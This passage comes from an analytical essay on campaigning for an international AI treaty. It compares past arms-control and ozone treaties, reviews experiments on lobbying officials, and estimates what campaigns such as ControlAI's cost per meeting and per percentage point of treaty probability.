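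Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these mines would replace more than a quarter of those that treaty members have destroyed. Ukraine is still a member but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war with Russia, which the treaty does not allow. Ukraine has since produced and used new mines.

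These states had given up mines when Russia seemed less threatening. Once they feared an invasion, they were bound by a ban that Russia had never joined. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have this weakness from the start, because its members would have good reason to leave as soon as they thought an outsider was getting ahead. A frightened government might ignore the exit conditions in MIRI's draft.

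The treaty's success also depends on states that haven't joined it. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about twice as many as in 2013, the year with the fewest casualties on record. About half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which is a party to the treaty. Unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty doesn't cover, caused some of these casualties. The treaty has greatly reduced its members' stockpiles, but it has had less effect in the places where mines now do the most harm.

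### Cluster munitions and the nuclear ban

Campaigners soon used the method again, this time against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Some of the bombs don't explode until someone picks them up. When the CCW's members could not agree on a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. More than 100 states have joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania withdrew from this treaty too, in March 2025.

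A ban on nuclear weapons was much more ambitious. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007 as a project of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the organisation that Lown and Chazov had founded. For decades, diplomats had discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, the idea that a country can prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments that had the weapons were the experts on deterrence. ICAN talked instead about what a nuclear explosion does to people, and a minister from Mexico or Austria could speak about that with as much authority as one from the United States.

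The campaign won the treaty in four steps:

1. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014.
2. At the last of these, Austria pledged to work for a legal ban and invited other states to do the same. More than 120 eventually did. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat in charge of disarmament, was central to this effort.
3. In December 2016 a majority in the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations, so the nuclear-armed states could not veto them.
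4. In July 2017 negotiators in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention.

The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty. More than 40,000 Dutch citizens had signed a petition for a ban, and pressure from the public and parliament had brought the reluctant government into the negotiations. But this pressure did not change the government's view of its own interests, and it voted no because it thought the treaty conflicted with its membership of NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons.

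All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations and none has joined. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they never intended to join. They argued that a ban was incompatible with the deterrence that they said had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. A state that disarmed under the treaty would also have to trust eight others, most of which it could not inspect closely. ICAN expected the nuclear-armed states to stay out, but hoped that a ban would make nuclear weapons seem shameful, as the landmine treaty had done for mines, and that banks, voters and allied governments would slowly turn against them.

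Nuclear-armed governments have shown little sign of this so far. The treaty came into force in 2021, and its first review conference is due in November 2026. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal. In May 2026, the members of the much older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which five nuclear-armed states have joined, also failed to agree on how to proceed, as UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* notes. ICAN can claim to have turned a widely held opinion into law, but that law does not bind any nuclear-armed state.

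### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons use sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013. Its leaders included Human Rights Watch and other veterans of the landmine campaign, who this time sought a ban before armies depended on the weapon. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first discussed the subject in Geneva in 2014.

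AI experts soon supported the campaign. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter warning of a global arms race and calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote an open letter to the CCW's members. They asked the members to find a way to protect people from these weapons, but did not propose one. They also regretted that the UN had cancelled the first meeting of a new group of government experts because several states had not paid their dues.

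The letters won a great deal of press coverage and made it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but they did not bind the people who signed them. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and Hassabis was one of two executives who defended the new policy in a company post, citing global competition for AI leadership. This is a reason to be cautious about the limits that AI executives endorsed in 2026.

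The CCW's consensus rule allowed a few military powers to stop negotiations. In December 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Forty countries were then asking for new international law. China was among them but wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

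In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized the CCW for responding with ten days of meetings a year and no mandate to negotiate. Opponents of a treaty were isolated in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It passed resolutions on the weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. But Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the 2024 text did not open negotiations either, because a small number of states, above all the United States, vigorously opposed it.

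### The 2026 review conference

On 4 September 2026, the expert group agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, according to a United Nations transcript, but left open whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states had told the group they were ready to negotiate from its text. Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to turn the text into a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. In October, a General Assembly committee approved a call for negotiations that 163 states supported.

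The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that negotiations begin, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that negotiators argued for hours over a handful of words. Some delegations rejected one of those words, "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

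The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the way to a treaty was still open. But states had missed Guterres's deadline. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter, as saying that they had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

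Meanwhile, an ICRC official told reporters in August that armies were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, although Al-Monitor (2026) reports that experts had not confirmed any case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Campaigners most want to prevent such targeting, which may not have happened yet, but no treaty bans it.

Consensus among 128 states is difficult even without determined opponents. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be only about 28%. Some observers and former military officials therefore want to negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and Norway did, but the military powers would probably not take part.

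Whether that matters depends on what share of the weapons they own. Suppose the military powers would accept a treaty with a strictness of 2 out of 10, while everyone else would accept 8. A consensus treaty would bind everyone at 2, while a breakaway treaty would bind only the willing at 8. If the military powers own a share *s* of the weapons, the breakaway treaty's average restraint across all the weapons is 8(1 − *s*), which is greater than 2 only when *s* is below 75%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any shame that a ban might bring on those who stay outside it. Still, the example suggests why a breakaway treaty suited landmines, which dozens of armies used, better than it would suit frontier AI, where American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models.

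### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. Its later support for a treaty is the best-known case of a company helping to regulate its own product, so campaigners who hope to recruit the heads of AI companies have good reason to study it, especially the order of events.

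| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs if credible research shows a significant danger |
| 1980 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes wider limits; DuPont helps organise an industry group to resist them |
| March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which sets no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
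| September 1986 | DuPont supports a protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide |
| September 1987 | 24 states and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, tells senators that the evidence doesn't justify stopping production |
| 15 March 1988 | An international panel reports that the ozone layer has already thinned, probably because of CFCs |
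| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
| June 1990 | The parties agree in London to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 |

DuPont made its phase-out decision six months after states signed the treaty, so the decision cannot have caused the treaty. The company was responding to new science. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that Heckert cited the panel's findings from the week before and gave no date for ending production.

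DuPont's 1986 decision is a better candidate. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) call it the critical moment in a controversy that lasted more than ten years. It split the industry, since European manufacturers still wanted room for growth, and it gave American negotiators a large domestic company that accepted limits in principle. DuPont also said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation gave companies a reason to make them. Regulators and environmental groups could then argue that a complete phase-out was practical.

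But the treaty went well beyond what DuPont had first proposed, which did not include a phase-out or even cuts. In September 1986 the company said publicly that it still saw no immediate danger but supported limits on emissions as a precaution. Its internal review had recommended holding production at its existing level. According to a hostile account by Greenpeace, DuPont representatives told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

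DuPont also changed its position under pressure. The NRDC, the group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, sued the EPA in 1984 to force a decision on CFCs. By mid-1986, EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, Joe Steed, and the head of the industry group both thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless companies acted first. DuPont's support was therefore partly a result of the regulation that people credit it with causing.

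International rules suited DuPont better than American ones. In the 1970s the United States had acted alone against CFCs in spray cans, and as a result its manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market while European companies kept selling. A treaty would bind those competitors too. The AI companies have the same reason to prefer common rules, but DuPont also expected to make money from the change. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Customers could afford this because the chemical was a tiny part of the price of the products they bought. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold increase would add $18, or less than 4%.

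CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up without changing much. AI companies would find a ban on more powerful models far harder to accept, because they have no substitute to sell and their investors are funding them to build those models.

### Who deserves credit for the Montreal Protocol

In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, spreads the credit among scientists, environmental groups, the American government and Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme. By November 1986 the American negotiating position was a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, much stricter than DuPont's position. Opponents inside the Reagan administration then tried to weaken it. The Secretary of State, George Shultz, and the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, defended it, and in June 1987 President Reagan sided with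 them against several members of his cabinet.

Reagan's choice is a clear success for targeted persuasion, but the people who persuaded him were senior officials with a detailed proposal, as Wiles and Bessent were in 2026. Campaigners had helped bring the subject to those officials' attention.

People who tell this story tend to give their own side a leading part. Benedick credits diplomacy, while DuPont later told Congress that it had committed to the phase-out "voluntarily and unilaterally" after evaluating the science. Maxwell and Briscoe try to correct both versions by stressing profit, but their evidence includes the ozone hole and the threat of regulation, which came before DuPont changed its position. DuPont would have had little reason to move without the ozone hole or the EPA. The United States would probably still have pressed for a treaty without DuPont, though against more opposition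 at home and on a slower timetable. So industry leaders did not cause the treaty, although DuPont made it easier to get and then easier to strengthen.

The Montreal Protocol also gave reluctant states a reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a government that stayed out risked losing its supply. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid much of the cost of switching, after which China and India joined. All 198 possible parties have now ratified the treaty, and they have ended nearly all CFC production. The weapons bans had nothing similar to offer Russia or the United States. MIRI borrows the idea in its plan to sell chips only to members, though China's reluctance to buy American chips weakens the incentive.

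### What persuading a few people added

In each of the three completed weapons bans, a handful of ministers and diplomats turned a popular cause into a negotiation. Unlike protesters, they could call a conference, set a deadline and choose voting rules that took away the major powers' veto. These officials were relatively easy to persuade because their countries gave up little. Campaigners for an AI treaty led by middle powers could probably recruit a minister like Axworthy in the same way, but that minister would not get the United States or China to join.

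The ozone treaty did bring in the states that mattered, but persuasion counted for less than visible damage, affordable substitutes, a penalty for staying out and the threat of American regulation. Campaigners helped create that threat through the lawsuit against the EPA. This suggests that campaigners may do more to change a chief executive's position by helping to pass a strict national law on AI than by getting a meeting with him.

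| Case | Who came to support it | Did the states that mattered join? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Axworthy, then officials in Austria, Norway and other smaller states; Clinton only in principle | No: the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out | Yes among members, who destroyed over 55 million mines; five left from 2025 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway's government and other willing states | No: the United States, Russia and China stayed out | Partly; members gave the weapons up, but others still use them |
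| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Diplomats in Austria, Mexico and Norway, then 122 governments | No nuclear-armed state joined | Not among nuclear-armed states |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | AI researchers, company founders, the UN Secretary-General and about 100 governments | No treaty yet; the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules | Little; armies already use some autonomous weapons |
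| CFCs, 1987 | Shultz, Thomas and Reagan; DuPont for limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 | Yes, eventually every state | Yes; production of CFCs has almost ended |

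## What controlled studies show about persuading officials

We can't test whether Kennedy and Khrushchev would have agreed on a test ban in 1963 without Norman Cousins. Political scientists instead study many officials, randomly choosing which ones receive a message, a visit or an invitation and comparing them with officials who receive nothing. If the groups are large enough, any difference in what they do afterwards is probably an effect of the approach. Almost all of these experiments involve mayors or legislators and small domestic decisions, and none involves a treaty.

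### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. The members all belonged to the same party and had not yet backed the bill. The supporters had all given money to political campaigns, but CREDO Action described them as "local campaign donors" to only a random third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, recorded whom each office sent to the meeting.

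| Most senior person at the meeting | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or anyone above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

A campaign without donors can therefore get a meeting about as easily as one with them, but it will usually talk to a junior aide. The top row compares only about 8 of 64 offices with 3 of 127, so the true advantage could be well above or below fivefold, though it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share in each group, so the better meetings had no visible effect on it. But nine is too few to show whether access changed anyone's position.

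Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no advantage for donors in an experiment that sent public records requests to cities in five American states. But cities must by law answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can refuse a meeting. Money probably helps most when officials have to ration their time, and few people ration it more strictly than a president. ControlAI's American results look much like those in the table's middle column, because it has met far more aides than members of Congress.

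### Whether evidence changes minds

The most encouraging experiment for campaigners took place in Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending its convention and invited them to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were using such letters. Attending the talk had raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points.

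So for every 100 mayors invited, about 38 attended and about four adopted a policy they would not otherwise have adopted. ControlAI's conversion rate of 48.5% is much higher, but it has no comparison group and counts signatures, which are easier for a politician to give than a new policy is to adopt.

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether research findings change beliefs, with 764 municipal officials. On average, the officials were willing to give up about $36 of an experimental budget to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found, and they moved their estimates towards its result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that American state and local policymakers also shifted towards expert findings, even ones that were awkward for their party.

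Officials may listen to evidence and still weigh it badly. In the standard model of learning, a person moves from an old estimate towards a new one by a fraction *k*:

*k* = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the new evidence)

If an official expects a school programme to raise test scores by 3 points and then reads a study that found 5, how far she should revise her estimate depends on how uncertain her belief and the study are. If they are equally uncertain, she should move halfway, to 4. If the study's variance is four times as large as her belief's, she should move only a fifth of the way, to 3.4. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested government officials, aid staff and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops, and found that participants paid too little attention to such differences in precision.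 Participants also changed their estimates more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. The officials were initially more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

Officials may discount a warning about extinction because it is bad news, though in this experiment bad news meant only that a programme worked less well than they had hoped. Their neglect of precision could help a campaigner who gives a confident figure for the risk of catastrophe, but it would equally help someone who gives a confident figure close to zero. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies from places like their own. Nobody can offer a study of that kind on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so campaigners may have to use real incidents instead, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

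### Who delivers the message

In 2016 a disabled veteran who had once interned in a Southern state legislature briefed 22 of its members face to face on bills to help veterans. A nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to 25 others. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, had randomly chosen which legislators each man would approach and which bills he would cover. Legislators cosponsored the bills at a rate of 16.3% without a briefing, 13.5% with the veteran and 26.7% with the staffer.

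The staffer's apparent success was partly luck, because he had been assigned two popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −2 to +10. The adjusted result doesn't prove that his briefings worked, although an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an increase of about 5 points. For the veteran, the range is roughly −5 to +3, so any benefit from his visits was small.

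This result casts some doubt on ControlAI's approach, since its staff are also outsiders who brief legislators in person. The veteran even had some advantages over them, because he knew the legislature well and nobody else was lobbying on his bills. However, the legislators he met probably already had rough opinions about veterans. Many of the legislators ControlAI meets have never heard the case that AI could cause human extinction, so a first briefing has more room to influence them.

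The other three experiments by Camp and colleagues are weaker evidence. Lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a Northern state and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. Those who received extra research or a lobbying email tweeted no more than the others, and in one experiment nobody in either group tweeted. Some legislators may never have seen the emails. The bills were also nearly finished, and a lobbyist may have more influence earlier, when someone is still deciding what a bill should contain.

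The setting seems to matter too. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues reported that lobbying legislators' staff on an education budget item raised the legislators' public support for it by 12 percentage points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. The same approach inside the capitol building did not work. Dinner allows a longer conversation with fewer interruptions, and it may make the guest feel obliged, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the longer conversation explains the effect, a campaigner spending a week in Washington would do better to have five long meals than 85 brief contacts.

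### What voters add

Messages from voters have a better experimental record than briefings from lobbyists. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) studied an email campaign for a smoking ban in New Hampshire. Legislators randomly chosen as targets were substantially more likely to vote for the ban. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Cole found that calls from constituents raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points. Camp and colleagues cite a study by Yan (2020) in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made no difference to state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

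For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled thousands of people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and privately sent half of the state's 70 House members the results for their own districts. The members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The researchers only told legislators what their voters thought, without pressuring them. A treaty campaigner could likewise take a local poll to a briefing, but it would help only if voters supported a treaty more strongly than their representative had assumed.

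Emails may count for less now than when Bergan did his experiment. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes a test in which Cornell researchers sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators. The legislators answered 17.3% of those written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a now very old language model. Once offices realise that software can write convincing letters from constituents, they have less reason to treat a large number of emails as a sign that voters care. This would weaken ControlAI's email campaigns, which had already produced few signatures.

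### Helping allies instead of converting opponents

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists often fail to change minds because they mostly aren't trying to. In their model, a legislator cares about many subjects but has little time and few staff. A lobbyist makes it easier to work on one of those subjects by supplying research, political intelligence and draft text. Legislators who oppose the lobbyist's goals don't want this help, but those who share them can do more on the subject without changing any opinion.

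Suppose an MP's office can spare five hours a month for AI, and an amendment takes fifty hours to prepare. The office would need ten months to do it alone, but only two if a campaign did forty of the hours. Alex Sobel's work on superintelligence fits this description well. ControlAI had input into his amendment and wrote his bill, and he could put both before Parliament because he already agreed with their aims.

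On this view, a campaign should first look for people who are already worried and have some power to act, such as members of the committee that will examine a bill. It should offer them practical help more than arguments. In the White House, this would mean helping Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles with drafts and evidence before trying to persuade David Sacks.

Hall and Deardorff's theory fits the common observation that lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, but as Kalla and Broockman point out, this could also be because legislators prefer to meet people who share their views. The theory fits less well when a legislator has no view yet. A campaign on a new subject has to find out who its allies are, and a first round of briefings does that even if it persuades nobody. Subsidising allies also doesn't help much with ratification, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who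 vote. Neither party has that many alone, so somebody would have to persuade senators who are not yet allies.

### Money and the advantage of existing policy

The largest study of outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues. They asked randomly selected Washington lobbyists what issues they were working on, and followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

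Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is unimportant. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so the two sides' resources were more equal than individual groups' budgets suggest. Wealthy interests had also helped shape the existing laws, so they could often win by keeping those laws in place. Donors might therefore get better meetings, as they did in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, without usually winning new laws.

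AI companies currently have this advantage, because they are free to keep training more powerful models unless a government acts. But when policy did change in the 98 cases, the change tended to be large. Officials can pay attention to only a few subjects at a time, so problems build up until an election or a crisis forces a decision, and by then a small adjustment may no longer be enough. A campaign can seem to achieve nothing for years and then succeed quickly, if it has a draft treaty and some committed officials ready at that point.

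That is a reason for patience, but campaigners could also use it to excuse any failure, because a campaign that has won nothing after three years may be about to succeed or may be one of the majority that never do. The sample also leaves out issues that no lobbyist was working on, so the figure of 5% probably understates the influence of money. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, describe the effect of lobbying on policy outcomes as contested. The effect is hard to measure partly because few legislatures systematically publish which groups lobbied on each bill.

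### Experiments on AI

The closest experiment to ControlAI's work took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a comparison group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, but the difference between the two is not meaningful.

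Those percentages are relative to the comparison group. If 10% of the comparison offices had responded, a 34% increase would mean that 13.4% of the offices sent a story responded. Clicking on a link also doesn't show that anyone changed their beliefs or their vote. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives examples of the stories, including ones about competition with China and the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, but doesn't mention a message about extinction. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, which gives some support to approaching politicians who are new to the subject.

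The same researchers then surveyed the legislators, but only 129 of 7,355 replied. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines the replies with case studies of AI laws in three states from 2019 to 2022. The parties cooperated easily at first, partly because neither had a settled position and both trusted academics. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to older party disputes, lobbyists organised, and legislators moved from setting up study groups to proposing restrictions. A ban on superintelligence would be about as strict as a restriction can be, so campaigners who need senators from both parties may have less time to win them over than they think.

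No published experiment appears to have tested the extinction argument on serving officials. One of the closest recent studies, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate after the talk was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. They had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would respond.

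The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that, in a test with 1,063 members of the public, existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the best. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), experts on European AI governance were asked about risks to democratic societies. Concentration of power was picked by 55% and disinformation by 46%, and several experts said such risks worried them more than existential ones. Neither study shows how an official reacts to a private briefing, but both suggest that Andrea Miotti's blunt approach, which starts with extinction, has to overcome some resistance.

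ControlAI could test whether its approach works, because it already contacts politicians who don't know it. About 600 MPs had not signed its statement by May 2026. It could invite a random half of them to a briefing, leave the rest alone for six months, and count how many in each half raised superintelligence in Parliament. If 2% of the uninvited MPs and 7% of the invited ones raised it, the test would need about 270 MPs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MPs talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it was, and ControlAI would have to delay some briefings it would rather hold now.

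### From reminder letters to a treaty

Some of these results plausibly apply to national leaders. Hjort and colleagues compare Brazilian mayors to heads of state, because both lead a government and can decide many things themselves. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like the officials in their study. A campaigner who briefs a leader's staff is therefore probably approaching the right people. The nonpartisan staffer's apparent advantage over the veteran is uncertain, but it fits an example from Britain, where Andy Burnham cited a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute.

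The main difference is that a campaign for an AI treaty would face opposition. No industry paid anyone to lobby the Brazilian mayors against reminder letters, whereas opponents of a treaty can argue that it would give China the lead in AI. President Trump got a call from David Sacks on the morning he was due to sign an order on AI, and he would hear from many more people if he considered a treaty. An experiment in which nobody argues back will overstate how well persuasion works against opposition.

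A treaty is also a far bigger commitment for a president than a letter is for a mayor. Even for that cheap and simple policy, about nine in ten of the mayors who attended the talk did what they would have done anyway. An average effect of 10 percentage points is useful when a campaign can reach hundreds of mayors, because dozens of towns will change their policy. There is only one president, and he already has firm views on AI, so his chance of changing course after a briefing is probably well below one in ten.

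The experiments are therefore a better guide to small, early requests, such as a signature, a parliamentary hearing or money for research on verification. They can't show whether rival governments would agree on a text, ratify it and keep to it. For those steps, campaigners have to rely on the historical cases, which involved decisions of a similar scale, although their causes are harder to separate.

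## What a campaign costs and what it might buy

A donor who wants an AI treaty has to choose between campaigns that measure their work differently. Some report their cost per meeting or the number of signatures they have collected, and two have published estimates of the chance that their work will end in a treaty. A campaign can calculate its cost per meeting or signature from its own records. But the chance of a treaty depends on what the US and Chinese governments do years later, and a donor can infer very little about it from a low cost per meeting.

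### Meetings, signatures and percentage points

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reports that its American tour of October 2025 cost about $180 per "high-value meeting". If that covers all 85 contacts, the tour cost about $15,300, or two months of the coalition's ordinary spending. But this excludes most of the money and unpaid work that made the tour possible. By October 2026 the coalition had used some 2,000 hours of unpaid work and $70,000 in grants, a total that omits the $45,000 grant of June. Dividing $70,000 by 85 gives about $820 per contact, and valuing the unpaid hours at $50 each raises this to $2,000. That is too high, because the money and time also produced the long memo on Trump's circle and a round-table meeting in Washington, so the true cost per contact is somewhere between $180 and $2,000.

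ControlAI's costs in Britain depend just as much on what one counts. About three people worked on briefing politicians for 16 months, or four years of staff time. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year with overheads, ControlAI spent $400,000, or $2,500 for each of its 160 meetings and $3,200 for each of its 125 signatures. Counting all of its roughly twelve employees makes both figures four times higher, although many of them worked on other countries or on advertising.

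To get from these figures to a treaty, a donor needs one more number:

cost per percentage point = cost per meeting ÷ percentage points that a meeting adds

If a meeting costs $2,500 and raises the chance of a treaty by a thousandth of a percentage point, each point costs $2.5 million. If it adds only a hundred-thousandth of a point, each point costs $250 million. A careful accountant could estimate the cost of a meeting to within a factor of two, but nobody knows its effect on the chance of a treaty to within a factor of a hundred. Some meetings also matter far more than others, and the one that recruited Alex Sobel probably mattered more than most of the others combined. A campaign could lower its cost per meeting by seeing people with less power, but this could raise its cost per point.

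### Multiplying along the chain

The chance of a treaty is the product of the probabilities of the steps toward it, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The campaign's effect is that chance minus the chance of a treaty without the campaign. The table gives an example with invented numbers and combines some of the seven steps from a first meeting to a working treaty.

| Step | With the campaign | Without it |
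|---|---|---|
| Someone close to the leader becomes convinced | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The leader comes to want a treaty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The government opens talks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The rival government agrees to a text | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both ratify the treaty and comply | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a working treaty | 0.18% | 0.07% |

In this example, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0018, or 0.18%. Only about 0.11 percentage points of that would be due to the campaign, because an accident or a worried employee might have convinced someone close to the leader anyway. If the whole campaign cost $5 million, each percentage point would cost about $46 million.

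Campaigners can reply that multiplying this many probabilities together gives too low an estimate. The steps tend to succeed or fail together, because an event that frightens one government will probably frighten its rival and its senators too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious AI accident, after which each of the last four steps has a 70% chance, and that otherwise the numbers in the table apply. The chance of a treaty with the campaign is then about 1.4%. Averaging each step over both situations and multiplying the averages gives only 0.36%. Correct conditional probabilities would avoid the error, but people rarely raise their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones succeeded.

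There may also be several routes to a treaty. A campaign that briefs legislators in eight countries, for example, doesn't depend on reaching a single adviser. Five independent routes with a 0.18% chance each would give a total chance of about 0.9%.

Both replies are sound, but they raise the estimate of the treaty's chances more than the estimate of the campaign's contribution. After a serious accident, many people would warn the president. If the chance that someone would convince his circle without the campaign then rises from 20% to 40%, the campaign adds only about 0.34 percentage points to the 1.4%.

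### The coalition's estimate

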